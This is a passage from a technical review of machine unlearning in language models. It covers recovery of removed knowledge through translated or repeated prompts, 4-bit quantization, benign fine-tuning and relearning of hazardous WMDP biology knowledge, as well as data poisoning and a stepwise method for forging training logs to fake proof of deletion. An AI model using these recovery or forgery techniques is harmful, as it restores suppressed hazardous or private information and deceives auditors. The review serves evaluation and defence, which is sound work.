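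Translating the questions had little effect. Gupta and colleagues asked the four unlearned models the questions in seven other languages, without any special prompting, and counted a leak when word overlap with the right answer exceeded 0.3. They found leaks in 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%). The rate was 10% in German for every method, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the right answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic would share almost no words with them, so the zeros are weak evidence of forgetting. They also warn against comparing these rates directly with those for the extraction prompts, because the measures differ.

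A user can also ask the same question many times. *Leak@k* (2025) points out that most evaluations check a single answer, generated by taking the most likely token at each step. A chatbot usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated attempts can reveal information that the single-answer test missed. If each attempt has a 2% chance of revealing a fact, the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts is 87%. For SimNPO, Rybak and colleagues found leaks on 2% of questions with one plain attempt and on 45% with 1,000 attempts. The control is important here too, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing a fact has a 63% chance of guessing it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

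Some prompts supply part of the forgotten material. Cong and colleagues, for example, gave each model true facts about a forgotten author before asking for another fact. Their own method, EASE, leaked the least of the seven methods compared, even though it leaves the original model's weights unchanged. Its overlap in four-word sequences was 0.007 or less.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often compress a language model before running it by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is known as quantization. Weights usually take up 16 bits, and common compressed versions use 8 or 4. The simplest method takes a block of weights and rounds each one to the nearest multiple of a step

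Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.4, the step is 0.05 with 4 bits and about 0.003 with 8.

Suppose unlearning moves one weight in the block from 0.112 to 0.110. Rounding to 4 bits turns both values into 0.10 and erases the change, while rounding to 8 bits gives 0.1125 and 0.1094, which still differ. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, a change of 0.002 moves about 4% of them across a boundary at 4 bits and 64% at 8 bits.

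Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, explain why 4-bit rounding can undo unlearning. To protect the model's other abilities, unlearning runs typically use learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or less, compared with the 10⁻⁴ or more often used in ordinary training. The weights therefore hardly move, and after rounding, most of them are the same as in a 4-bit copy of the original model.

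The argument is incomplete because the few weights that cross a boundary change by a full step. In the example, 4% of the weights change by 25 times as much as before, so the average change stays the same. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the model's behaviour also returns.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on MUSE. The table shows scores on the news articles before and after rounding to 4 bits.

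| Model | Reproducing the forgotten articles | Answering questions about them | Performance on retained material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Ascent alone | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Ascent with retain loss | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
| Ascent with drift penalty | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | 23.1 → 45.8 |
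| NPO with retain loss | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 |
| NPO with drift penalty | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 33.3 → 48.8 |

Unlike the prompt studies, this experiment includes a retrained model as a control. The retrained model scored 36.0 on questions about the articles after rounding, and the original scored 54.4. The four methods that protect the model's other abilities scored between 50.1 and 53.7, recovering 77 to 96% of the gap between the retrained and original models. Performance on retained material also rose, so an operator who checked only general ability would think that rounding had improved the model. Plain ascent's scores stayed at zero only because it had already ruined the model.

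Zhang and colleagues report that, across MUSE's news and books, these four methods left an average of 21% of the knowledge in place before rounding to 4 bits and 83% after. They calculated these percentages without subtracting a retrained model's score. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. Two 4-bit methods that use sample text to adjust the rounding gave nearly the same results as simple rounding.

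Later work found the same weakness in other models and looked for ways to avoid it. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that unlearning on Llama-3.2-1B was generally weaker after 4-bit rounding than after 8-bit. Unlearning with the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* mostly survived rounding. The unlearned model's score on questions about MUSE's news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8 after rounding but stayed below the retrained model's 35.4.

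### Making the change large enough to survive

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the weights more. A high learning rate damages the model when applied to all of it, so they used one only on the parts of the network where the forget-set gradient was largest. For ascent with a retain loss on MUSE's books, this reduced the compressed model's score on questions about the forgotten material from 33.7 to 4.8. The retrained model scored 24.1, so the method removed too much. The uncompressed model's score on a general trivia test also fell from 6.7 to zero. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as very sensitive to its settings.

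Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, left the original weights W₀ frozen and trained a separate correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

A and B are matrices whose shared dimension r is much smaller than the dimensions of W₀, and α scales the correction. Restricting the update to this form allowed learning rates of 10⁻⁴ or more without destroying the model. The researchers merged the correction into the weights before rounding, so rounding could still erase it.

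On MUSE's books, NPO with a retain loss then scored 58.1 on retained material when quantized to 4 bits, compared with 50.2 for ordinary unlearning. The privacy-leakage score for gradient ascent with a drift penalty moved from −25.7 to −5.9, where zero matches the retrained model. But the method pushed scores on the forgotten books close to zero, far below the retrained model's scores.

Pruning, another form of compression, sets a model's smallest weights to zero. If unlearning works partly by adjusting weights that were already small, pruning erases those adjustments. An operator who plans to release a compressed model should run the tests on the exact compressed version. If the uncompressed weights are public, anyone can compress them, so the operator needs to test common compression formats as well.

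### Harmless further training

Fine-tuning an unlearned model for a new purpose can bring back removed information even when the new data do not contain it, an effect called benign relearning. Results on the BLUR benchmark had suggested that the effect was strongest when the new data were about the forgotten topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, ICLR 2026) found that having sentence structure similar to the forgotten data matters more than sharing its topic.

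The earlier comparison was flawed because BLUR's datasets differed in size, so one pass through the larger ones trained the model for more steps. Most of the advantage of related topics disappeared when every dataset got the same number of steps and recovery was measured at its highest point during training. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even training on meaningless Latin filler text recovered about as much as training on passages about Harry.

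For a cleaner test, they removed ten invented authors from Llama-2-7B with ascent, NPO or SCRUB. The information they tried to recover was the authors' full names. They compared two datasets for further training, neither of which gave the answers to the test questions:

- The same-topic set contained other questions about the ten forgotten authors, such as where they were born.
- The same-structure set asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

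To measure how similar two sentences were in structure, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracted the result from 1. For example, turning "born in Rome" into "born in Oslo" takes four edits over 12 characters, which gives a similarity of 0.67. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the same-structure set and 0.23 for the same-topic set.

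The table shows how often the unlearned model produced the exact full name, alongside results for a retrained model given the same further training.

| Training steps | Unlearned, same topic | Unlearned, same structure | Retrained, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The retrained model produced none of the names, so the new data can't have given them away or made them easy to guess. The names must have come from information that unlearning had left in the weights. With only ten forgotten authors, each name changes the rate by about ten points, but the difference between the two sets is much larger. All three unlearning methods showed the same pattern. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, and further training on the same-structure set brought them back completely.

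Yoon, Hong and colleagues also tested knowledge from pretraining, using ten questions about Harry Potter. A passage that answered five of them had little effect, but similarly worded questions about other fictional worlds restored most of the model's performance. This is weaker evidence than the TOFU result, because no retrained model exists for comparison and practice on short questions may improve a model's answers generally.

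### Why sentence structure matters

The answers in TOFU often use the same stock sentence, with only the name changing. During unlearning, updates from different examples all raise the loss on that shared wording, while each name appears in only a few examples. Yoon, Hong and colleagues measured the loss separately on the stock wording and the names, and found that it rose more on the stock wording.

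They then supplied the stock wording that begins the answer and let the unlearned model continue. It produced the right name about 90% of the time, even when it no longer answered the question alone. Unlearning had mainly stopped the model from generating that opening. Training on other authors' names restores the opening, and the model then completes it with the forgotten names.

Their remedy is to vary the questions before unlearning. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write several versions of each forget-set question, then discarded any that changed the meaning or were too alike. The questions' average similarity to the same-structure training set fell from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of ascent on the varied questions, further training recovered none of the names, and supplying the start of the answer no longer worked either. Llama-3-8B, a smaller open model, wrote versions that protected the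 model almost as well.

Unlearning with varied questions also did less damage, because the names disappeared in fewer steps. Word overlap on questions about retained authors was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original wording. But even the model with the higher score had lost much of what it should have kept, since the same type of model scored about 0.98 on TOFU before unlearning in Maini and colleagues' experiments. That damage may explain some of the resistance to recovery.

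The finding is a practical problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A company can reject training data that mention a forgotten person, but it has no obvious reason to reject ordinary questions that have the same form. The training can also take little compute. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that updating a small low-rank correction, of the kind Abitante and colleagues used, recovered names faster than updating all the weights.

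Hazardous knowledge can also return. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set. None of the methods it tested withstood this training, and nearly all of the lost performance on WMDP's biology questions returned within 200 steps. Applying the original unlearning update again removed some of the recovered performance. A company that controls the weights can reapply the update after each customer fine-tunes the model, but not to copies that other people have downloaded.

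## Why the result behaves like alignment fine-tuning

A model that has learned to refuse a question can often still answer it. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning and refusal training were similarly easy to undo. This may be partly because the two kinds of training change the weights in almost the same way.

### Ascent as a negative reward

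Developers do much of their alignment fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs. The model writes an answer y to a prompt x, a person or program gives the answer a reward R(y), and the policy-gradient rule updates the weights:

w_new = w_old + η R(y) ∇ log π(y | x)

A positive reward makes the answer more likely, and a negative reward makes it less likely. Now let y be a fixed text from the forget set, with a reward of −1. The loss on that text is ℓ = −log π(y | x), so the rule becomes

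w_new = w_old − η ∇ log π(y | x) = w_old + η ∇ℓ

This is the gradient ascent update, and averaging the loss over tokens only rescales η. By the same algebra, an ordinary training step on a retained text is a policy-gradient step with a reward of +1, so descent-ascent rewards the retained texts and penalises the forgotten ones. Adding a drift penalty gives a common form of reinforcement learning on language models, in which a similar penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

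*CE-U* (2025) makes the same connection starting from reinforcement learning. Some algorithms score several answers to one prompt and subtract the average score, which gives every below-average answer a negative weight. The paper describes the resulting update as weighted gradient ascent, with the same convergence problems. It also finds gradient ascent in the part of the DPO update that makes the rejected answer less likely.

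Ascent penalises text from a fixed list, while most reinforcement learning trains on answers the model writes itself. In that kind of reinforcement learning, the model seldom receives a penalty for an answer it has almost stopped giving, whereas ascent keeps penalising the listed text at nearly full strength. If a one-token answer has probability p, the average push on its logit is ηp(1 − p) when the model writes the answers and η(1 − p) under ascent. At p = 0.01, these are about 0.01η and 0.99η.

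Reinforcement learning on stored answers has the same problem. A standard correction multiplies each update by the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the model that generated it. NPO's ratio r has the same form, but its denominator is the answer's probability under the original model. At β = 1, NPO's weight is about 2r once r is small, so late in a run NPO applies roughly twice the corrected penalty.

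Gradient ascent has the missing-targets problem because its update does not use the retrained model. It penalises a text it is meant to forget even if a model retrained on the retained data would give the same answer.

The algebra shows what the objective penalises, but not what happens to the information in the weights. Ordinary training also fits the policy-gradient rule, yet it stores information. In the setting that Melamed and colleagues analysed, where the examples are almost unrelated, a single ascent step does subtract one example's contribution. Whether ascent does so in a large network has to be tested by experiment.

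### How far the representations move

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of two open models, Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, before unlearning, after unlearning, and after a short period of further training. The six main unlearning methods were ascent alone, ascent with a retain loss, ascent with a drift penalty, NPO with and without a drift penalty, and training on random labels.

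One of their measures finds the direction in which a layer's activations vary most and calculates the cosine between that direction before and after. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the layer's activations more broadly and runs from 0 for unrelated patterns to 1 for identical ones.

After a single removal request, the activations had moved only slightly, even where the outputs had changed a lot. Ascent alone lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on a forget set of scientific abstracts and code from 78.9% to 58.2–65.4%, depending on the learning rate. With a drift penalty, accuracy fell to 66.2–71.0%, and one pass of training on the forget set brought it back to about 77%. With random labels, accuracy also ended at about 77%, but this is weak evidence of recovery because it had never fallen below 74.3%.

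Xu and colleagues describe the damage to retained material after one request as modest, at 2 to 5%, but gradient ascent alone caused a drop of 11.5 to 16 percentage points.

Neither result alone shows that the information stayed in the weights. Training on the forget set supplies the removed text again, so it would also improve a model retrained without that text. Such a model's activations would also be close to the original's, because the forget set is a tiny part of the pretraining data. Training on retained or unrelated text also restored performance, though more slowly. This is stronger evidence that the information remained, because that text did not contain what the model had supposedly lost.

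With a high learning rate, about 100 successive requests could push accuracy on both forgotten and retained material close to zero, and further training did not repair the model. CKA had fallen sharply in the deeper layers. Under gentler settings, repeated ascent still ruined the outputs, but the activations stayed similar and a short period of training restored the model's abilities. NPO did much less damage. After six requests at 3 × 10⁻⁵, a high learning rate for these experiments, it had caused only a mild, easily reversed drop.

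Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to where the weights change. A small change near the output can ruin the model's probabilities while leaving the earlier layers' features intact, so a little training can reconnect them. When many layers change by a large amount, the errors compound because each layer receives altered activations from the one before.

Only further training restored the models whose outputs had collapsed but whose activations were intact; prompts, jailbreaks and 4-bit rounding did not. An operator who tried only those three could therefore mistake a recoverable model for one that had lost the information.

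Two other papers give narrower evidence that unlearning differs from retraining. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning leaves persistent traces in a language model's outputs and internal representations, which a detector can use to identify an unlearned model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* extends TOFU to five languages and reports that forgetting in one language carries over unevenly to the others, most strongly between languages that share a script and family. A penalty on particular wordings could easily produce this pattern, whereas removing the underlying fact should affect every language.

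### Why matching outputs is not enough

Two models can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds. For example, two models might each predict w·φ, where φ is the activation that an input produces and w is a weight in the output layer. If model A has φ = 1 and w = 1, and model B has φ = 2 and w = 0.5, both predict 1.

If we now train only w for one step on that input, the step subtracts ηφg from w, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. The prediction therefore changes by −ηgφ², which is four times as large for model B as for model A. If B is the unlearned model and A is the retrained one, no test of their current outputs would distinguish them, but B would relearn faster.

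Dolgova and colleagues prove more generally that two models agreeing on a set of inputs will still agree after one such step on any of those inputs only if the inner products between the inputs' representations are the same in both models. The more these inner products differ, the larger the models' total disagreement after the steps.

They then compared the features learned by retrained image classifiers with those left by eight unlearning methods. They removed one category from each of CIFAR-100's 20 groups, a fifth of the training data. None of the methods closely reproduced the retrained features. A method based on influence estimates left the features almost as they were in the original model. Others changed the features substantially without bringing them close to those of the retrained model.

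These unlearning methods can also remove features that a retrained network would have, which lowers accuracy on other tasks, so suppression does not fully describe their effect. The researchers froze each network's features and trained a new output layer to recognise flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% for retrained networks, 89.7% for the original ones, 84.4% after descent-ascent and 75.5% after training on random labels. For networks unlearned with SalUn, which updates only selected weights, restoring the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not.

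*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tests the same idea on language models, with unlearning that appears perfect when judged by outputs alone. The researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control model on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the control's predictions on both languages until almost no difference remained. For comparison, they trained a randomly initialised network to match the same predictions.

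The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the control, while the new network learned it about as fast as the control. The result was the same when the researchers removed multiplication and division from a model and kept addition and subtraction. Both students had learned to give the same outputs, so the difference must come from the weights they started with.

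The control model makes this stronger evidence than most relearning tests provide. But the evidence is about whole abilities, and in the language experiment the removed ability accounted for half of the training data. A single person's record might leave much less behind in the model after unlearning.

### Moving the answers to a new network

Unlearning may last if the model is distilled into a randomly initialized student. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the operator first suppresses the unwanted ability in the teacher, a new student can learn the teacher's behaviour without inheriting its weights.

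*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tested distillation with teachers that had gone through descent-ascent, RMU, or MaxEnt, which trains a model towards uniform predictions on the forget set. In every case the student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and some students came close to the control model. The suppression step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering before retraining requires checking all of it.

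The student also inherits the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher unlearned with RMU scored 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, while the teacher unlearned with MaxEnt scored 80% and 1.3%. Distillation worked less well after RMU than after MaxEnt.

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so the paper also starts students partway between the teacher and a random network:

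w_student = (1 − α) w_teacher + αβN

N is a set of random weights like those training normally starts from. α controls how much of the teacher to erase, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the student keeps 40% of each of the teacher's weights and gains noise at 6% of the usual starting size. The operator then trains the student on the teacher's outputs until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material. The paper calls the whole procedure UNDO.

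A larger α gave more resistance but took more training. For Korean, α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% as much computation. That saving is far smaller than the factor of hundreds of thousands that makes gradient ascent attractive. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one could unlearn first and get the same benefit with little extra computation.

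UNDO did less well on WMDP. With α = 0.25 on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, it slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity questions, but the average score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers suspect that they distilled too briefly, using an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

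### Influence on other outputs

Training examples can also affect a model's answers to seemingly unrelated questions. In one type of data poisoning attack, the attacker makes small changes to some training images but keeps their correct labels, which causes the trained model to misclassify a different image. Retraining without the altered images removes the effect. Gradient ascent on the altered images lowers the probability of their correct labels, but its objective has no term for the attacker's target image.

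In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested whether eight unlearning methods could undo data poisoning. They typically poisoned 1.5% of the training data, trained a model and gave the unlearning method every poisoned example as the forget set. The models were ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, and the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training computation.

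The researchers also designed a harmless poison that makes leftover influence easy to measure:

1. Add random Gaussian noise ξ, with standard deviation s, to each chosen training input, and keep a copy of the noise.
2. After training and unlearning, compute the gradient g of the model's loss with respect to the original, noise-free input.
3. Calculate I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (s‖g‖), which measures how closely the gradient lines up with the noise.

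If the model never saw the noise, the values of I follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noise raises the mean. For 750 images (1.5% of CIFAR-10), the average has a standard error of about 0.04, so even a mean of 0.1 would be detectable. Unlike U-LiRA, this test does not require hundreds of extra models, but the tester has to add the noise before training.

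Most of the methods looked successful under an ordinary loss-based membership test, partly because that test detected few training examples even before unlearning. The noise test showed that none of them had fully removed the poisoned data's influence.

A third type of poison lowers accuracy on everything. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on new images after ten epochs of unlearning.

| Poisoned images | Before unlearning (%) | Gradient ascent (%) | Further training on clean data (%) | Retrained (%) |
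|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.7 | 10.0 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| 1,000 | 77.2 | 10.0 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| 1,250 | 69.6 | 10.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

Ascent reduced the classifier to chance accuracy on ten classes. Further training on the clean data repaired most of the damage without using the forget set. Further training usually failed to remove the other two poisons, while ascent reduced their effects on ResNet-18 but not on GPT-2. No method matched retraining across the attacks.

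Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on linear models. First, poisoned examples move the weights farther than randomly chosen clean ones do, so removing their influence takes more steps. Second, they move the weights in directions that clean examples barely affect, much as the five removed points did in Georgiev and colleagues' regression experiment. The second explanation accounts for why further training on clean data fails, but not for why ascent fails, because ascent uses the poisoned examples.

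*MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied with the type and setting of the attack. When an attacker gave training images false labels, one method could remove 2,500 of them and keep the image classifier accurate, but it could not do both with 5,000. Attackers choose poisoned data for its effect on other outputs, so ordinary records will usually have less of this effect. The experiments still show that a method can pass a common membership test and leave some of the data's effect on other outputs in place.

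### More selective updates

Further training does not recover some unlearned information. After Yoon, Hong and colleagues varied the wording of their forget set, ascent removed names that further training could not recover. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on random pairs of names and birthdays, then unlearned them. Further training did not recover the birthdays, although the same kind of test recovered facts learned in pretraining. A random birthday has little connection with the rest of the data, and the theoretical results for nearly unrelated examples predict that such information is easier to remove.

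Most facts depend on parts of the model that other facts also use. Gradient ascent on "The capital of France is Paris" can make "Paris" less likely by damaging the model's use of the word "capital". In one small test, it also lowered the probability of Rome as the capital of Italy, by about three-quarters as much as it lowered the probability of Paris. Training on other sentences about capitals could repair this damage and make "Paris" likely again.

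Selective unlearning tries to prevent this damage. One simple version calculates two changes for every weight, one that would raise the forget-set loss and one that would lower the retain-set loss, and applies the first only where both have the same sign. Suppose ascent would raise one weight by 0.02 and lower another by 0.03, while training on retained text would raise both. The method changes the first weight and leaves the second alone. Descent-ascent adds the two changes, so a strong ascent gradient can still move a weight in a direction that harms retained text.

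In small-scale experiments, selective updates withstood later fine-tuning better than less selective ones, but an attacker who fine-tuned on the forgotten material itself could still restore much of it. Xu and colleagues also identified a case where the forgetting seemed irreversible and the model kept its other abilities, but found this exceptionally hard to achieve.

### Plain ascent and its successors

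The negative-reward identity is exact for plain ascent, and it extends to descent-ascent through the positive reward on retained text. The resulting models can still differ from those produced by alignment fine-tuning, which usually gives the model a preferred answer and keeps it fluent by limiting how far it can drift, while plain ascent does neither. A short, gentle run can leave a model that resembles one trained to withhold an answer, with most of its knowledge recoverable. A long or repeated run damages the model, sometimes permanently, and the comparison no longer applies.

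NPO resembles alignment fine-tuning more closely. Its loss is derived from a preference-training loss, its penalty fades as the model becomes less likely to produce the text, and its effects in Xu and colleagues' experiments were mild and easy to reverse. AltPO is full preference training, with invented facts as the preferred answers. RMU pushes activations towards a random vector instead of penalising a text, so the identity does not apply to it. The argument that RMU suppresses the information depends on how much of it testers have recovered.

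Datamodel matching and EASE aim for an estimate of the retrained model's outputs, so the objection that the method ignores what retraining would do doesn't apply to them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* trained the bilingual model on the control's actual outputs, a better target than any estimate, but the model still relearned Korean quickly. Better targets can therefore bring a model's answers closer to a retrained model's without removing what its old weights stored.

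## Deciding what may be claimed about the removed data

After an operator runs gradient ascent, someone will ask what happened to the data, perhaps the person who requested removal, a regulator or a court. "We removed your data" could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What gradient ascent can supply |
|---|---|---|
| We deleted the data | Records of which copies the operator erased, and of what later training runs used | Nothing, and the operator has to keep the data until the run is over |
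| The data's remaining influence is below a stated limit | A proved (ε, δ) bound, and an audit showing that the operator ran the procedure in the proof | Nothing, because ascent has no such bound |
| The model no longer gives the information | Tests with direct, reworded and hostile prompts on the version people will use | Often this, for the prompts and versions tested |
| Leaks are rarer than a stated rate | A random sample of prompts like those the model will receive, large enough for that rate | Sometimes a low rate, for prompts of that kind only |

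Deleting the stored data supports only the claim that the data is no longer stored, because deletion doesn't change the model's weights. An operator without a proof can also report the measured distance between the model and one retrained without the data, along with the test and sample size used. This measurement is evidence about the data's remaining influence, but it doesn't set a limit on it.

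People who ask for removal also want different things. *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) distinguishes never having known something (or forgetting it exactly), forgetting it imperfectly, and knowing it but not acting on it. Someone who objects to a company learning from her medical records wants a model that never learned from them, so an output filter that only blocks what the model reveals doesn't give her what she wants. Gradient ascent aims at imperfect forgetting, though the recovery tests suggest that many of its results are closer to knowing something but not acting on it.

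In practice, developers have usually chosen suppression. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, summarise a July 2025 meeting between technical researchers and data-protection regulators. The researchers agreed that developers were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning, and that most relied on filters.

### The case for reserving the word "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues want researchers to say "machine unlearning" only when a method starts from a precisely specified forget set and aims to match a retrained model. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of output likelihood, and give other names to refusal training, fact editing and filtering. They consider all of these methods useful, but object that researchers promise to remove data and then measure only whether the model fails to answer. In the slides for their talk, *The Term "Machine Unlearning"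 Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), they advise anyone who controls outputs to describe the work as output control and not to claim deletion.

Gradient ascent can leave a model with derived capabilities, which are abilities it gained from the forget set and can use on other material. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and its score on new problems rises from 40% to 60%. The developer later has to remove the solutions and runs gradient ascent on them. The model now fails on the original problems but still scores 58% on new ones. A model retrained without the solutions would score 40%, so the developer has kept 18 of the 20 percentage points gained from the unauthorised data.

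That 58% would count as a success on the usual tests, where methods score higher for preserving general ability. Yoon and colleagues therefore want separate tests of any ability the model plausibly learned from the forget set, scored by how close the unlearned model comes to the retrained one. If the retrained model lacks the ability, the unlearned one should lack it too. The argument matters most for large or distinctive forget sets, and less for something like one person's address, from which a model learns almost nothing it can use elsewhere.

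Yoon and colleagues agree that blocking the information is often enough if the only danger is that users will see it. If retraining is too expensive, they recommend using a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the data came in, and stating what it substitutes for. A retrained model may make up an answer, or give the right one because the retained data also contain it. They accept both results because their definition concerns the influence of the forget set and does not guarantee that the model will answer accurately or decline to answer. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term, provided that each variety came with its own guarantee and evidence.

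### The case for guarantees on outputs

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, take nearly the opposite position. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but is certified not to reveal it over one that never trained on the data but may still reveal private facts about that person. They want unlearning to mean a statistical guarantee about the model's outputs, and they have three objections to using the retrained model as the standard.

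Two models with nearly the same weights can behave differently. Suppose a model predicts a·b·x, with a = 1,000 and b = 0.001. At x = 1 it predicts 1. Raising b to 0.002 changes the weight vector by about a millionth of its length but doubles the prediction. Alkhatib and colleagues flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers, which moved the full weight vector by at most 2% of its length. Accuracy fell by between 12 and 82 percentage points.

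This is a good reason not to judge unlearning by the distance between two sets of weights. An (ε, δ) bound on the weights also covers the outputs, so this doesn't count against certified unlearning, although Alkhatib and colleagues say it does. But the certificate sets no absolute limit on what the model may reveal. If a model retrained without the removed data would reveal an address 2% of the time, the certificate doesn't require the unlearned model to reveal it less often.

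Another objection is that retrained models can produce the unwanted content. When Alkhatib and colleagues prompted CommonCanvas for SpongeBob SquarePants, the image generator drew recognisable versions of him, although it was trained on openly licensed pictures. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with Mickey Mouse and traces it to openly licensed personal photographs that show the character, such as holiday pictures from Disney World. Retraining without Disney's own images would leave those photographs in the training data.

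Yoon and colleagues would say that the retrained model is behaving correctly here, because the retained data support the output. But if a rights holder wants the model to stop producing the pictures, the operator needs output control, whatever name the operator gives it.

### Forging a proof of removal

The remaining objection is that an operator can fake the evidence. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) starts from a training log that lists the saved weights, the batch of examples and the settings at each step. An auditor can repeat any step and check that it leads to the next saved weights, allowing a small error because different hardware rounds numbers differently. A log that passes this check and doesn't include a person's record looks like proof that the operator trained without it.

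The forgery works because a training step uses only the average gradient of its batch. Suppose a model has one weight, and a batch contains the record, with gradient 0.3, and another example with gradient 0.5. The average is 0.4. If the dataset also contains two examples with gradients 0.2 and 0.6, the operator can log those instead. Their average is also 0.4, so the step produces the same weights. After replacing every batch that contained the record, the operator has a log of training without it and hasn't changed the model.

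A real network has millions of weights, and the two average gradients have to agree on all of them. Thudi and colleagues' attack therefore looks for an approximate match:

1. Draw a random pool of examples that excludes the record.
2. Form many random batches from the pool.
3. Keep the batch whose update comes closest to the saved weights.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish that a model has unlearned data by inspecting its final weights, or even a log of how training reached them. In their view, an outsider can audit only whether the operator ran a particular algorithm designed for such audits.

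Later work makes the attack look less practical. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much honest repetitions of a training step differ because of hardware and software. Existing forgeries often left errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who sets the tolerance by the honest errors would catch them. An exact forgery would need a different batch of valid examples, such as images with permitted pixel values, that gives the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly drawn example has a vanishingly small chance of working as a forgery.

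These results do not rule out a cleverer attack. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known attacks. Its system uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator show, without revealing the data, that it carried out a computation.

Alkhatib and colleagues treat forgery as a reason to give up comparison with retraining. Their argument relies on a theorem about a forger who can choose any batches and draw new examples without limit, which real operators cannot do. Forgery also affects only the evidence, since a false log does not change whether the operator trained on the record. To address forgery, Thudi and colleagues propose auditing the algorithm, which would work equally well for retraining and certified unlearning.

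An audit establishes much less for gradient ascent. It could confirm that the operator took twelve ascent steps on the right file at a given learning rate, but no theorem bounds how much of the data's influence remains after those steps.

### A bound on outputs, with numbers

Alkhatib and colleagues define output control with two conditions:

P(acceptable answer to a retained input) ≥ 1 − α

P(unacceptable answer to a forgotten input) ≥ β

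The operator chooses α, β and a score that decides which answers are acceptable. If "acceptable" means correct, the model must usually be right on retained inputs and wrong on forgotten ones. Alkhatib and colleagues also suggest scoring answers for private or copyrighted content. An unacceptable answer would then be a leak, so the operator has to reverse the second condition.

Their worked case uses conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's single guess into a list of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the operator has nine labelled photographs that were not in the training data, and allows an error rate of α = 0.2. Each photograph's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In order, the scores are

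0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70, 0.90

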